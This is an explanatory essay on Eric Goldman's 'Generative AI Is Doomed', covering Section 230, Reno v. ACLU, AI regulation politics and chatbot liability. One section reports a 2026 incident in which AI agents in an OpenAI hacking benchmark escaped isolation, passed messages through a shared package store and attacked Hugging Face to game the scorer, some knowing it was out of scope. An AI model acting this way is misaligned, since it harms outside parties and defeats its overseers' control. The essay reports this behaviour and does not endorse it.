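# Eric Goldman's "Generative AI Is Doomed": the argument, its reception and the record since 2024

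## The essay and the internet law it looks back to

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, code or other content in response to a user's request. In *Generative AI Is Doomed* (2024), Eric Goldman argued that lawmakers would cripple generative AI, and might destroy it, by passing too many laws, which he called a "regulatory tsunami". He based this prediction on a comparison with the internet of the 1990s, which met mostly friendly lawmakers and within a few years had strong legal protection against lawsuits and regulation. In his view, generative AI has neither advantage.

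Goldman is a professor at Santa Clara University School of Law in California and co-directs its High Tech Law Institute. Before he taught full time, he practised in Silicon Valley for eight years, the last two as general counsel of Epinions, a website that published consumers' reviews. *The Internet's Last True Believer*, a profile in Santa Clara Magazine, traces his best-known cause, the defence of Section 230, partly to that job, where he saw how much a company that lets anyone post depends on the law. Section 230 is the 1996 US law under which online services are generally not liable for content that others provide. He has since defended it in articles, court briefs, testimony and a long-running blog, and it is the law he has in mind when he compares AI's legal position with the early internet's. When he announced the talk on his blog, in *Why Generative AI is Doomed*, he called it his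 first contribution to the academic literature on AI and described his stance as contrarian.

The essay exists in several versions. Goldman delivered it on April 16, 2024 as the twenty-fifth Nies Lecture at Marquette University Law School in Milwaukee, where he had once taught. On April 25 he posted a 19-page paper, also dated April 16, on SSRN, an online archive of research papers. The alumni magazine *Marquette Lawyer* printed an edited text in its Fall 2024 issue. The journal version, *Generative AI is Doomed* (Goldman, 2025), begins at page 150 of volume 29 of the *Marquette Intellectual Property & Innovation Law Review*. In a curriculum vitae, Goldman (2025) calls the magazine text a shortened version of the journal article. The cuts seem to have left most of the wording intact, since passages that Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* quoted from the 2024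 paper appear almost unchanged in the magazine.

In the abstracts of the paper and the journal article, Goldman predicts that regulation will "limit or even negate" the benefits of generative AI, and he calls for a new regulatory approach, quickly. He is more pessimistic in the body of the magazine text, where he says he has "no good ideas" for a better outcome and dismisses as "ivory-tower fantasy" the notion that today's regulators would do anything to shield the technology.

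### The dilemma before Section 230

Section 230 addressed a problem in defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Someone who repeats a defamatory statement can be as liable as the person who first made it, but courts have long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper chooses what it prints and is liable for it, while a bookshop or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that something on its shelves was defamatory. When people began to post on commercial online services, judges had to decide whether those services were more like publishers or distributors. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for a course on internet law, reprints the two decisions that reached opposite conclusions.

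In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), CompuServe carried Rumorville, an outside firm's daily newsletter of gossip about broadcast journalism. A would-be competitor sued over items in it, including one that called its product a "new start-up scam". CompuServe could not read the newsletter before the firm loaded it onto the system. The federal court in New York compared the service to a library with "little or no editorial control" and applied the standard for distributors. It ruled for CompuServe because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the company knew or should have known of the statements.

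*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) reached the opposite result. An unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of "major criminal fraud" over a stock offering. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and volunteers and contractors known as Board Leaders who could delete messages. It received about 60,000 new messages a day and argued that nobody could review them all by hand. The state trial judge nevertheless held that Prodigy's policies, technology and staffing made it a publisher (Ain, 1995). The ruling settled Prodigy's legal status and left the rest of the libel case for later, but the decision on status frightened the industry.

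Together, the two decisions favored services that did not moderate. Prodigy had tried to keep its boards civil and took on a newspaper's liability as a result, while CompuServe had exercised no such control and escaped liability. Goldman calls this the "moderator's dilemma". Justice Ain had considered the worry that services would respond by giving up moderation, but he rejected it because he expected the market to compensate them for the extra risk. In support, he cited a 1993 article that Goldman had written as a law student under his name at the time, Eric Schlachter. Congress passed Section 230 to undo Ain's decision, and Goldman became a persistent defender of the statute.

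### How Section 230 works

Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman from California, wrote the law with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. According to Cox (2020), they wanted to counter both the "perverse incentive" that the Prodigy ruling created and a bill by Senator James Exon of Nebraska that made it a crime to post "indecent" material where minors could see it. The Senate adopted Exon's measure in 1995 by 84 votes to 16, after a short televised debate in which Exon lobbied colleagues with a binder of printed pornography. According to a study that Cox cites, 52% of the senators who voted for it had no internet connection. Two months later the House passed the Cox-Wyden alternative by 420 to 4. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 included both measures.

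This history only partly fits Goldman's description of the mid-1990s as a "remarkable and exceptional phase of regulatory humility". The House vote fits it well. The Senate vote looks much more like what he fears for AI, because legislators who barely knew the technology and were alarmed about children voted for criminal penalties on speech.

The core of Section 230 is a 26-word sentence in *47 USCS § 230*. Under it, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else who creates or develops the content, even in part. Another clause protects services that remove material they consider objectionable.

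Suppose a user of a neighbourhood forum falsely claims that a local dentist drills healthy teeth to run up bills. Before 1996, the dentist could sue both the user and the forum. If the forum had house rules and someone enforcing them, the reasoning in the Prodigy case made it a publisher of the post, even if no moderator had read it. If it had neither, the reasoning in the CompuServe case protected it until it knew or had reason to know about the libel. But a letter from the dentist could be enough to give it that knowledge, so the safe course was to delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false.

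Under Section 230 the dentist can still sue the user, but her claim against the forum fails whether the forum moderates heavily, badly or not at all. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even after a service has been told that a post is false, and most courts followed that reading. The forum is not protected for anything it contributes itself. If a staff member adds that the dentist has lost her licence, the forum is an information content provider for that line and is responsible for it. Much of the AI debate is about whether a chatbot's operator is in the position of the forum or of the staff member. *Section 230* (2023), an explainer by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes the law as a bar on most civil suits over what others say, though not an absolute one. It does not apply to federal criminal law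 or intellectual-property claims, for instance.

In a brief to the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Goldman gave three reasons to value the immunity beyond its effect on who wins, according to Santa Clara Magazine. He said that it protects speech beyond what the Constitution requires, sets one national standard, and lets courts dismiss cases early, before legal costs do the damage a verdict would have done. When he writes about AI, he relies most on the national standard. Section 230 preempts, or overrides, inconsistent state law, and Goldman argues that this discouraged state legislatures from passing internet laws in the first place.

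Judges built a good part of this protection. Dickinson's *Section 230* (2025), a history of the case law, traces the interpretive "steps and missteps" by which courts constructed an immunity that he considers poorly equipped for technological change. Courts can also weaken it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, a long-time supporter of the law, argued in a post on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the ruling removed the part that mattered, the power to get bogus cases thrown out at the earliest moment. He added that courts had already been weakening the statute for three or four years. If he is right, the protection that Goldman says AI lacks is now weaker, even for the internet, than it was in the internet's early years.

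### Reno v. ACLU and the First Amendment

Civil-liberties groups and others immediately challenged Exon's indecency rules, known as the Communications Decency Act, and the Supreme Court struck them down in June 1997 in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The ACLU, the lead plaintiff, hosts the opinion as *Supreme Court Decision Striking Down the CDA* (1997). Seven justices joined it in full, and the other two agreed in part. The Court objected that the law, to protect children, suppressed a large amount of speech that adults have a right to send and receive, and that it used terms such as "indecent" without defining them. The existing ban on obscene material survived, as did Section 230, which nobody had challenged.

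The ruling mattered beyond pornography because of the standard the Court applied. American law had long allowed the government more control over radio and television than over print, and the government wanted similar control online. The justices considered the usual grounds for regulating broadcasters (a history of extensive regulation, a scarcity of frequencies, the "invasive" way a broadcast enters the home) and found that none applied to the internet. Online speech therefore got full First Amendment protection, which MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment describes as the same high level of protection that print enjoys.

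Goldman quotes a different part of the opinion, which describes the internet as "a unique and wholly new medium of worldwide human communication". The Court took that phrase from the trial court's findings of fact and did not base its decision on novelty. This slightly helps AI, because it may be easier to show that AI is unlike broadcasting than that it is as new and as admired as the internet was in 1997. Goldman's own doubts are about the unsettled question of whose speech an AI system's output is, and about changes in the Supreme Court's membership and attitude to precedent.

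He adds that *Reno* "surely discouraged" some 1990s lawmakers from regulating the internet. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence.

### What Goldman means by generative AI

Goldman took his definition from ChatGPT, which described generative AI as a subset of artificial intelligence techniques that create new content resembling the products of human creativity or problem-solving. He emphasizes the word "subset". He argues that people associate "AI" with machines that think for themselves or with murderous drones, while generative AI as he saw it in 2024 remained under human control. It was also related to simpler tools that nobody feared, such as the predictive text in Google Search and Gmail.

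Public awareness of generative AI grew in 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and the chatbot ChatGPT. Both were powerful and easy to use, and millions of people tried them. Goldman calls this the "Generative AI Epiphany" and expects historians to treat it as a turning point in relations between humans and machines. It also set off worries about problems such as student cheating, job losses and a flood of junk online.

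He then separates two uses of the technology. One is the *content generation function*, which means making new works, such as when a programmer has a system write and debug code, a job seeker drafts a cover letter, or a lawyer gets a first version of a contract. Goldman thinks the largest gain is that more people can take part. Generative AI turns "non-artists into artists", he argues, and because amateurs far outnumber experts, he expects creative work that the cost of training used to rule out. He gives his own slides as an example. He says he has no artistic talent, so his former student Jess Miers produced the illustrations, using Google's Gemini to help write the instructions and DALL-E to draw the pictures. Some requested details never appeared, and Miers sometimes had to override DALL-E's tendency to draw people as white and male. Goldman concedes that this automation will displace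 workers, but compares it to automation in farming and manufacturing, where people moved on to other parts of the job.

The *research function* is the use of generative AI to find and understand things. It can find material that a keyword search would miss, and Google and Bing had already added it to their search engines by the time Goldman spoke. Errors do a different kind of harm here, because someone asking a question may believe a wrong answer, whereas someone drafting a cover letter can correct it before sending it. Goldman suggests that the law could expect users to check the output in both cases. This would suit the industry, but it is more persuasive for the cover letter than for the question, since people often ask because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

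Goldman argues for the benefits of both functions with examples and an analogy to the internet, whose best uses nobody predicted in 1995. He does not try to measure those benefits.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its history, the essay comes to this:

1. Lawmakers are more hostile to generative AI than their predecessors were to the internet in the 1990s. Goldman puts this down to decades of frightening films, a general backlash against technology companies, sharper partisanship and the presence of very large firms in the field from the start.
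2. No liability shield, meaning a rule that blocks lawsuits or regulation aimed at a service, restrains these lawmakers. Congress has passed no equivalent of Section 230 for generative AI, and Goldman "wouldn't bet on" the Supreme Court giving it the protection that *Reno* gave the internet.
3. The resulting laws will be ignorant, censorial and partisan, and they will differ from state to state.
4. Regulation will therefore destroy the technology, or the cost of complying will confine it to a few large firms.

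Goldman's argument depends mostly on its second step. Hostile lawmakers alone are not enough to doom a technology. The Senate passed Exon's bill overwhelmingly, but the Court threw it out. Goldman acknowledges that current state efforts to dictate how internet services edit and operate "might fail in court", but he fears that the courts will let such laws stand for generative AI. The first step matters less, but he needs it to explain why the laws would come so early and in such numbers.

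## Goldman's reasons why AI meets more hostility than the early internet

Goldman offers his four explanations for this hostility (films, the backlash, partisanship and large firms) as hypotheses. He says all of them could be true at once and concedes that he has found no single cause. He is firmer about the contrast he wants them to explain, which is that lawmakers held back in the 1990s, while today "the regulators are intervening early, in a massive and unrelenting way".

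### Congress in the 1990s

To show how Congress treated the early internet, Goldman quotes Section 230, which declared a policy of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". But the Telecommunications Act that included Section 230 also contained Exon's criminal penalties for indecency, and Congress passed three more internet laws in 1998. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act made it illegal to break copy protection and set conditions that websites must meet to escape liability for their users' infringements. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act required commercial sites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The Child Online Protection Act, a second attempt at Exon's goal, threatened commercial site operators with fines and prison if they let minors see material "harmful to minors". Courts blocked it before it took effect,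 and the government lost the case in 2009.

That makes four restrictive laws in under three years. But each law addressed a particular problem, such as piracy or children's data, whereas many AI bills try to regulate the technology itself, so a weaker version of Goldman's contrast still holds.

He also assumes that regulatory restraint made the internet flourish. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2024) disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, though she isn't replying to him, as her draft predates his lecture. She accepts that Europe is far behind. Its companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73% for American ones. But she attributes the gap to Europe's fragmented market, weak capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. The timing supports her case, since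 most of the European laws she lists date from 2016 or later, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants.

Her argument is weaker against Goldman's narrower claim about Section 230. If a website can be sued for libel over any user's post, investors and lenient bankruptcy courts cannot solve that problem.

### Frightening films

Goldman argues that older science fiction seldom featured anything like the internet because its plots tended to depend on scarce information, so people met the real internet without preconceptions. But AI had been a villain for decades. He writes that if an older film depicted AI, "it invariably turned murderous", and so generative AI "never got a honeymoon period".

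Goldman is wrong that films "invariably" portray AI as dangerous, since the droids in *Star Wars* are a counterexample. Film also showed the dangers of computer networks. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and a House committee cited the film in 1984 while Congress was writing its first computer-crime law. That episode supports Goldman's view that films influence lawmakers, but it weakens his contrast between AI and the internet. He offers no survey or other evidence that people who fear generative AI got the fear from films.

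Goldman's view that the fear has no other basis is a bigger problem. He writes that, for his purposes, "it doesn't matter that 'generative AI' isn't autonomous at all", because the label alone is enough to scare people. A reader of the newsletter Faster, Please! objected that this misses the argument for acting early. People can make that argument without thinking that current models could cause a catastrophe. They worry that lawmakers will act too late if they wait for models that could. Goldman himself qualified his assurance that humans control generative AI with the words "for now".

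### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models acted as AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. In each task, agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and they also used it to reach the internet.

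*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Some joined in after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. The attack was also pointless, because most agents already had the right flag by cheating, and the further check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

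OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools disputed this, saying that humans had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, replied in effect that nobody had told it to go after Hugging Face and that it did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". METR's report, published a month later, supports Shea-Blymyer on this point, since agents that noticed they were out of scope were not simply following instructions. Cools is still right that people chose the conditions. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarise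 the argument of David Hoffman, a Duke professor who likewise sees a failure of governance and wants outside oversight of such tests.

Neither reading of the attack supports Goldman's argument. If the agents acted on their own, fear of autonomous AI has a basis beyond films. If OpenAI was careless, lawmakers have an ordinary reason to regulate it. The attack is also hard to dismiss as involving a different kind of AI, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, as well as a more capable internal model.

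The 2026 break-in by agents with hacking tools does not justify every AI law. It is no reason to control what a chatbot writes about vaccines or abortion, the kind of regulation Goldman fears most. It also cannot explain why lawmakers were hostile in 2024.

The incident also undercuts Goldman's one practical suggestion, to rebrand generative AI so that it sounds less like "AI". He thought that talking about content generation and research would calm the public and make it more obvious that the First Amendment applies. Those labels are fair for a tool that drafts cover letters, but they don't cover agents that act on other people's computers. A name that left out this ability would mislead the public about what now worries it. Companies also have little reason to drop a term that attracts customers and investors.

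### Moral panic and evidence

Goldman expects "moral panics instead of the facts" to drive some AI laws. A moral panic, a term the sociologist Stanley Cohen made famous, is public alarm out of proportion to the evidence of harm. The media amplify the alarm, and it often ends in demands for control. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the idea to the whole history of technology law and independently arrives at a suspicion of new AI statutes similar to Goldman's.

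Dickinson describes a pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church praised the printing press as a "divine art" before it drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 a psychiatrist told a Senate subcommittee that comic books had influenced every delinquent or disturbed child in his study, and publishers who feared legislation adopted a code that restricted comics for decades. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) had already applied a similar pattern to generative AI. It predicted that the fear would peak and then fade as people got used to the technology, but warned that policymakers were more likely to act on it than in the past.

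A list of panics that faded leaves out the alarms that were justified, but one of Dickinson's examples, the early fear of elevators, was justified. He presents it as part of the pattern, yet he also reports that the first freight lifts were notoriously unreliable, often with catastrophic consequences. Safety mechanisms helped to overcome people's distrust.

The concern about lifts had better evidence behind it than the concern about comics. Anyone could see what happened when a lift fell, but most American children read comics in the 1950s, so finding that delinquents read them showed very little. By this standard, fear of a robot army looks more like the concern about comics, while the concern about hacking agents looks more like the one about lifts, because the company responsible and an outside investigator both documented what happened.

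Much of the debate falls between these cases. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes restrictions on chatbots' output, refers to a "panic" in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) but also tells AI firms to take the tragic cases behind it "extremely seriously". That is reasonable, since people can overreact to a real harm. Calling something a panic therefore does not settle whether a particular law is good, which requires comparing the law with the harm.

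### The EU AI Act as an example of ignorance

Justified alarm can also produce bad law if legislators do not understand what they are regulating. Goldman's example is the European Union's AI Act. He says its "near-final draft" in 2022 "didn't contemplate generative AI at all" and that the drafters had to scramble after ChatGPT appeared.

This is partly right. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already required labels on deepfakes and required that people be told when they were dealing with a machine. But it lacked rules for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The 2022 text was also not very close to final, because the European Parliament did not vote on its position until June 2023.

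The late repair left defects. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems, the finished products, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last of these plausibly fits the Hugging Face break-in.

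Dickinson would say that such mistakes are unavoidable. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge a legislator would need is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it does not exist until they face a choice. He would therefore leave AI to general law on matters such as fraud, contract and injury, which courts can adapt case by case. He is an awkward ally for Goldman because he also objects to special rules that protect a technology. His examples include Section 230, which gives online businesses an immunity that offline ones lack. The same objection would apply to the AI version of Section 230 that Goldman wishes for.

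### The techlash and partisanship

Goldman's next explanation is the public mood. He says the internet arrived when people celebrated technology, while generative AI arrived during the "techlash", a wave of anger at technology and especially at the largest technology companies. Because several of those companies also lead in generative AI, people were "primed to dislike it" before they understood it.

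Goldman treats the shift in public mood as a prejudice, but it could equally be a lesson from experience. From the 1990s to 2022, people lived with the services that light regulation made possible. Bradford describes Americans as increasingly recognising the harms that technology companies cause. Someone who regrets how little lawmakers did about social media has a reason, good or bad, to want them to act earlier on AI.

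A hostile public also does not guarantee hostile laws. Bradford observes that Congress had passed no major reform of the technology industry despite growing support for one. The White House then moved away from regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) recounts that President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American AI in his first week in office, and that a few weeks later Vice President Vance told Europeans that their regulations had held them back. But in June 2026, according to Lawfare, the administration used export controls, without any new statute, to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. The techlash is a poor explanation for this action, because the administration had presented itself as the industry's friend.

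On partisanship, Goldman argues that any service that publishes content must prioritise some of it, which inevitably produces anecdotes of political bias. Few people looked for such anecdotes in the 1990s, but now each party collects them and demands laws that favour its own side, which he calls an "existential threat" to generative AI. He denies that the tools "are actually biased in partisan ways", but he cites no measurements. It is also riskier to deny bias in a chatbot than in a search engine, because developers train a chatbot how to answer political questions, and outsiders can test whether its answers lean one way.

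Partisanship can block laws as well as produce them. Bradford blames partisan gridlock for Congress's failure to pass the technology bills before it. Goldman's explanation therefore works best for states where one party controls the legislature and can pass bills without the other's support. It is less useful for Congress, where the parties usually have to agree.

### Do the incumbents want regulation?

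The leading online services of the mid-1990s, such as AOL, were fairly small. The biggest companies were the telephone companies that sold internet access, and they were happy to gain customers. Goldman says generative AI, by contrast, had large incumbents from the start. OpenAI had raised more than $13 billion by the time he spoke. He argues that such firms can treat regulation as another business expense and may even welcome it, because it hurts smaller rivals more. He therefore thinks OpenAI's calls for regulation were "more likely" an attempt to hinder competitors, and that regulators who agreed were "being played".

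In May 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. He also said that the rules should spare smaller companies, which suggests that he was not trying to crush them. But requiring a licence for the most capable models would still make it harder for other companies to catch up.

OpenAI's behaviour changed when California considered an actual law. SB 1047 would have made developers adopt safety plans and face liability for catastrophic harm, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, so small rivals were largely exempt. OpenAI had reason to support the bill if it mainly wanted safety rules. In August 2024 it opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government.

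In 2025 the industry went further. According to *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, its advocates spent the first half of the year pushing for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with no federal rules in exchange. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. An opinion piece from the National Education Policy Center, hostile to the industry, describes a continuing campaign ahead of the 2026 elections, in which companies sue states, pressure legislators and try to slip preemption into bills Congress has to pass.

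These companies seem to be acting out of self-interest, supporting rules that bind others, rather than welcoming regulation. Dickinson notes that in March 2025 OpenAI urged the government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. He also describes how large technology companies lobbied to shape California's 2018 privacy law rather than to kill it. Rules do burden small firms more in some cases. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky left the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

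Goldman is right that incumbents can profit from regulation, but this does little to explain why lawmakers are hostile. At most it would explain why nobody resists the lawmakers, but by 2025 the companies were resisting hard. The 99–1 vote is also hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators do what the industry wants.

### How readers received the essay

On his blog, Goldman said he hoped to provoke "discussion and reflection" among advocates of regulation. He suspected that some of them might want to kill generative AI outright. Few of them seem to have answered him in print. There is little direct criticism of the essay, and most of it comes from anonymous readers.

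Goldman discussed the essay for 49 minutes on the Techdirt podcast on May 14, 2024. Techdirt's friendly announcement said that his prediction stood out from others that were "too speculative or just not very interesting", but the comments under it were critical. One reader rejected the idea that the tools Goldman describes turn non-artists into artists, and said that they devalue art as a career. Another attacked his comparison with automation in farming and manufacturing, saying that farms still depend on badly paid migrant workers and that many factory workers lost their jobs and did not find better ones. Both comments are more about the benefits of generative AI than the law, but the second is relevant to a real gap in the essay, since Goldman says little about what happens to displaced workers. A third reader thought his warning about unforeseeable uses sounded like the arguments telecom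 companies make against consumer protection.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, summarised the essay in a paragraph without criticising it. The warmest response came from James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please! and argues for faster economic growth. He agreed with all four explanations ("Check, check, check, and check") but did not test them against the history of the 1990s. He singled out as "really good" Goldman's legal point that generative AI has no equivalent of Section 230. He also endorsed Goldman's prediction of a feedback loop between regulation and market concentration, and compared it with a loop of his own, in which gloomy stories lead to bad policy, bad policy to slow growth, and slow growth to more gloomy stories.

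## Who is legally responsible for what a chatbot says

Pethokoukis praised the legal point that generative AI has no equivalent of Section 230. That point depends on who counts as the author of a chatbot's answer, which American law has not settled. Goldman lists four possibilities (the model's operator, the user, both, or neither) and does not choose among them.

### Four possible authors

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a local builder, and it falsely replies that the builder has committed fraud, though no website has ever accused him of it.

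If the company that runs the chatbot counts as the author of the statement, the builder can sue it much as he could sue a newspaper, and the company has the same First Amendment defences as a newspaper. For example, if the builder were a public figure, he would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

If the user counts as the author because the model only carried out instructions, the homeowner bears some or all of the liability. This makes more sense for someone who tells a chatbot to write an accusation and then posts it online than for this homeowner, who only asked a question. Defamation requires communicating the falsehood to a third person, and the homeowner has told nobody, so the builder would probably have no case. Any free-speech rights in the answer would belong to the homeowner, and the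 company would be more like the maker of a word processor.

If the chatbot company and the homeowner both count as authors, the builder could try to sue either, and both could claim free-speech protection. Goldman calls this a hybrid "without clear legal precedent", so nobody knows how a court would divide the blame. If neither is the author, the builder has nobody to sue. But then neither of them has any speech of their own to defend, which would leave lawmakers freer to dictate what chatbots may say.

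The best way for an AI company to claim constitutional protection for its chatbot's words is to say that they are the company's own, but saying so makes the company legally responsible for them.

Goldman assumes that no liability shield spares companies this choice, but he does not examine whether Section 230 already covers chatbots. If Section 230 does cover them, his assumption is partly wrong.

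### Does Section 230 already cover chatbots?

In 2023 the technology-policy scholar Matt Perault argued in Lawfare that ChatGPT helps create its own outputs, so Section 230 does not cover them. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, took the same view. Cox told the Washington Post that when someone challenges ChatGPT's content as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense".

Jess Miers, the former student who made Goldman's illustrations, disagreed with all three of them in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She relied on a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, in which the court held that a website loses its immunity only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com therefore had no immunity for drop-down menus with allegedly discriminatory options, but it kept its immunity for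 a blank box in which users could write what they liked. Miers compared ChatGPT to the blank box. She also noted that courts had protected Google's summaries of search results and its autocomplete suggestions, even though Google's software produces both.

Miers's comparison works best when a chatbot repeats a falsehood from a real web page. It doesn't fit the builder example well, because the accusation of fraud came from neither a web page nor the homeowner. In the comments under her post, Miers conceded that the argument about remixed content was not her strongest. She preferred to argue that the user creates the content by writing the prompt, but the homeowner only asked a question about the builder.

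By 2026 Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, had changed her mind. Elizabeth Nolan Brown quotes her in the libertarian magazine Reason (*This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026) as saying that chatbots "generate speech that expresses the developers' own editorial framing". On that view, developers are at least partly creators of the speech, and Section 230 does not protect them. Miers still thinks liability is hard to justify when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. She expects generative AI will eventually need a new immunity designed for its mixed authorship.

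Under her new position, Section 230 would not protect the companies, but they would have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection because the outputs would count as their own expression. In 2023 she had described ChatGPT as little different from an ordinary search engine.

Brown also raises Goldman's idea of co-creators for cases in which a user induces a chatbot to produce illegal speech, and says it is unclear how Section 230 would apply. The statute protects the companies less than she suggests. A company that creates content "in part" is an information content provider for that content, so it would normally lose the immunity if a court found it to be a co-author. Brown takes only this idea from the essay and does not discuss Goldman's prediction of doom. She concludes that courts should work out the details case by case and that Congress should not exclude AI from Section 230 altogether.

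Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such an exclusion in 2023. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* objected that the bill defined generative AI so broadly that a search engine or social network could lose its protection just by adding an AI feature. It also asked why the senators needed a bill if Section 230 did not already cover AI. That objection is weaker, because legislators often pass laws to remove doubt.

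Even a company that persuaded a court to apply Section 230 would now gain less from it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit took away the immunity from being sued. Its ruling applies in California, where OpenAI and Google are based.

### Should Congress create a shield?

Goldman imagines Congress passing an immunity for generative AI modelled on Section 230. He thinks it would delay the wave of regulation and keep the industry competitive for longer. He does not discuss its terms because he considers such a law politically impossible.

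Perault agreed that Section 230 does not cover chatbots as written, but wanted Congress to extend it to them at least in part. In passages that Miers quotes, he warned that companies open to a lawsuit over any answer would offer fewer products, vary them from state to state and suppress legitimate speech to be safe. Google and Microsoft could afford the legal bills, but start-ups might not be able to. Techdirt adds that the main benefit of Section 230 is that it lets companies get lawsuits dismissed early. Google would probably win many defamation cases without it, but only after the parties had exchanged evidence, which accounts for much of the expense.

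The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which supports Section 230 for user posts, opposed a shield for AI in *Sorry Sydney*. It argued that companies were rushing barely tested products to market and that, with few other rules in place, lawsuits were one of the only checks on them. A shield would let the companies keep the profits while other people bore the harm. To the point about start-ups, it replied that a national restaurant chain can also afford a food-poisoning suit more easily than a small café can, and nobody thinks small cafés should therefore face less liability.

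Public Knowledge published this in 2023, when its author had found ChatGPT to be mostly "a fun toy". He was willing to reconsider if the benefits became clear and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. The benefits are much clearer now, but it is harder to show that frivolous lawsuits are holding them back, because the cases that have gone furthest involve deaths and serious false accusations.

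The law professor Eugene Volokh raised a difference that is harder to dismiss, which is that the victim of a libellous forum post can still sue whoever wrote it, while a false claim invented by a chatbot has no human author to sue. In a 2023 paper that Brown quotes, Volokh wrote that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Under such immunity, the builder could lose his business over the false accusation and have no legal claim.

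A narrower immunity could avoid this. Congress might protect a company until someone tells it about a specific falsehood, then hold it liable if it fails to act. That would resemble the old rule for bookshops, which courts rejected for websites in *Zeran*. Such a rule encourages companies to suppress anything that draws a complaint, but this would do less harm here, because blocking a chatbot's false claim about a builder does not silence a person, as removing a user's post would.

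Congress could also separate the two things that Section 230 does. It could override state laws that dictate what chatbots say, which are Goldman's main concern, and still let people sue over libel and injury. Volokh's objection would not apply to such a law.

### Are a chatbot's outputs protected speech?

Without a statute to protect them, AI companies' best hope is the First Amendment, but Goldman doubts it will help them much. He expects lawmakers to ignore it entirely until courts decide who creates an AI output, and he believes many AI bills are defensible only if the First Amendment does not apply.

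Peter Salib supplies the theory such lawmakers would need in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a chatbot produces text. The AI has no constitutional rights. Its developers do not write the rules it answers by, cannot predict what it will produce, and built it to express almost any opinion, including ones they reject. He compares them to parents, who do not speak through their children. Users are not speaking either, because they ask questions to hear something they did not already think. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company isn't either.

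Salib would still give chatbot outputs some protection. People have a right to hear things, even from speakers without rights, and they use chatbots as tools for their own writing. Courts apply a milder test to laws that burden listening or the tools people use to speak. Salib wants that milder test because he thinks laws against AI-assisted bioweapons or cyberattacks will have to restrict outputs directly, and might not survive the strictest test.

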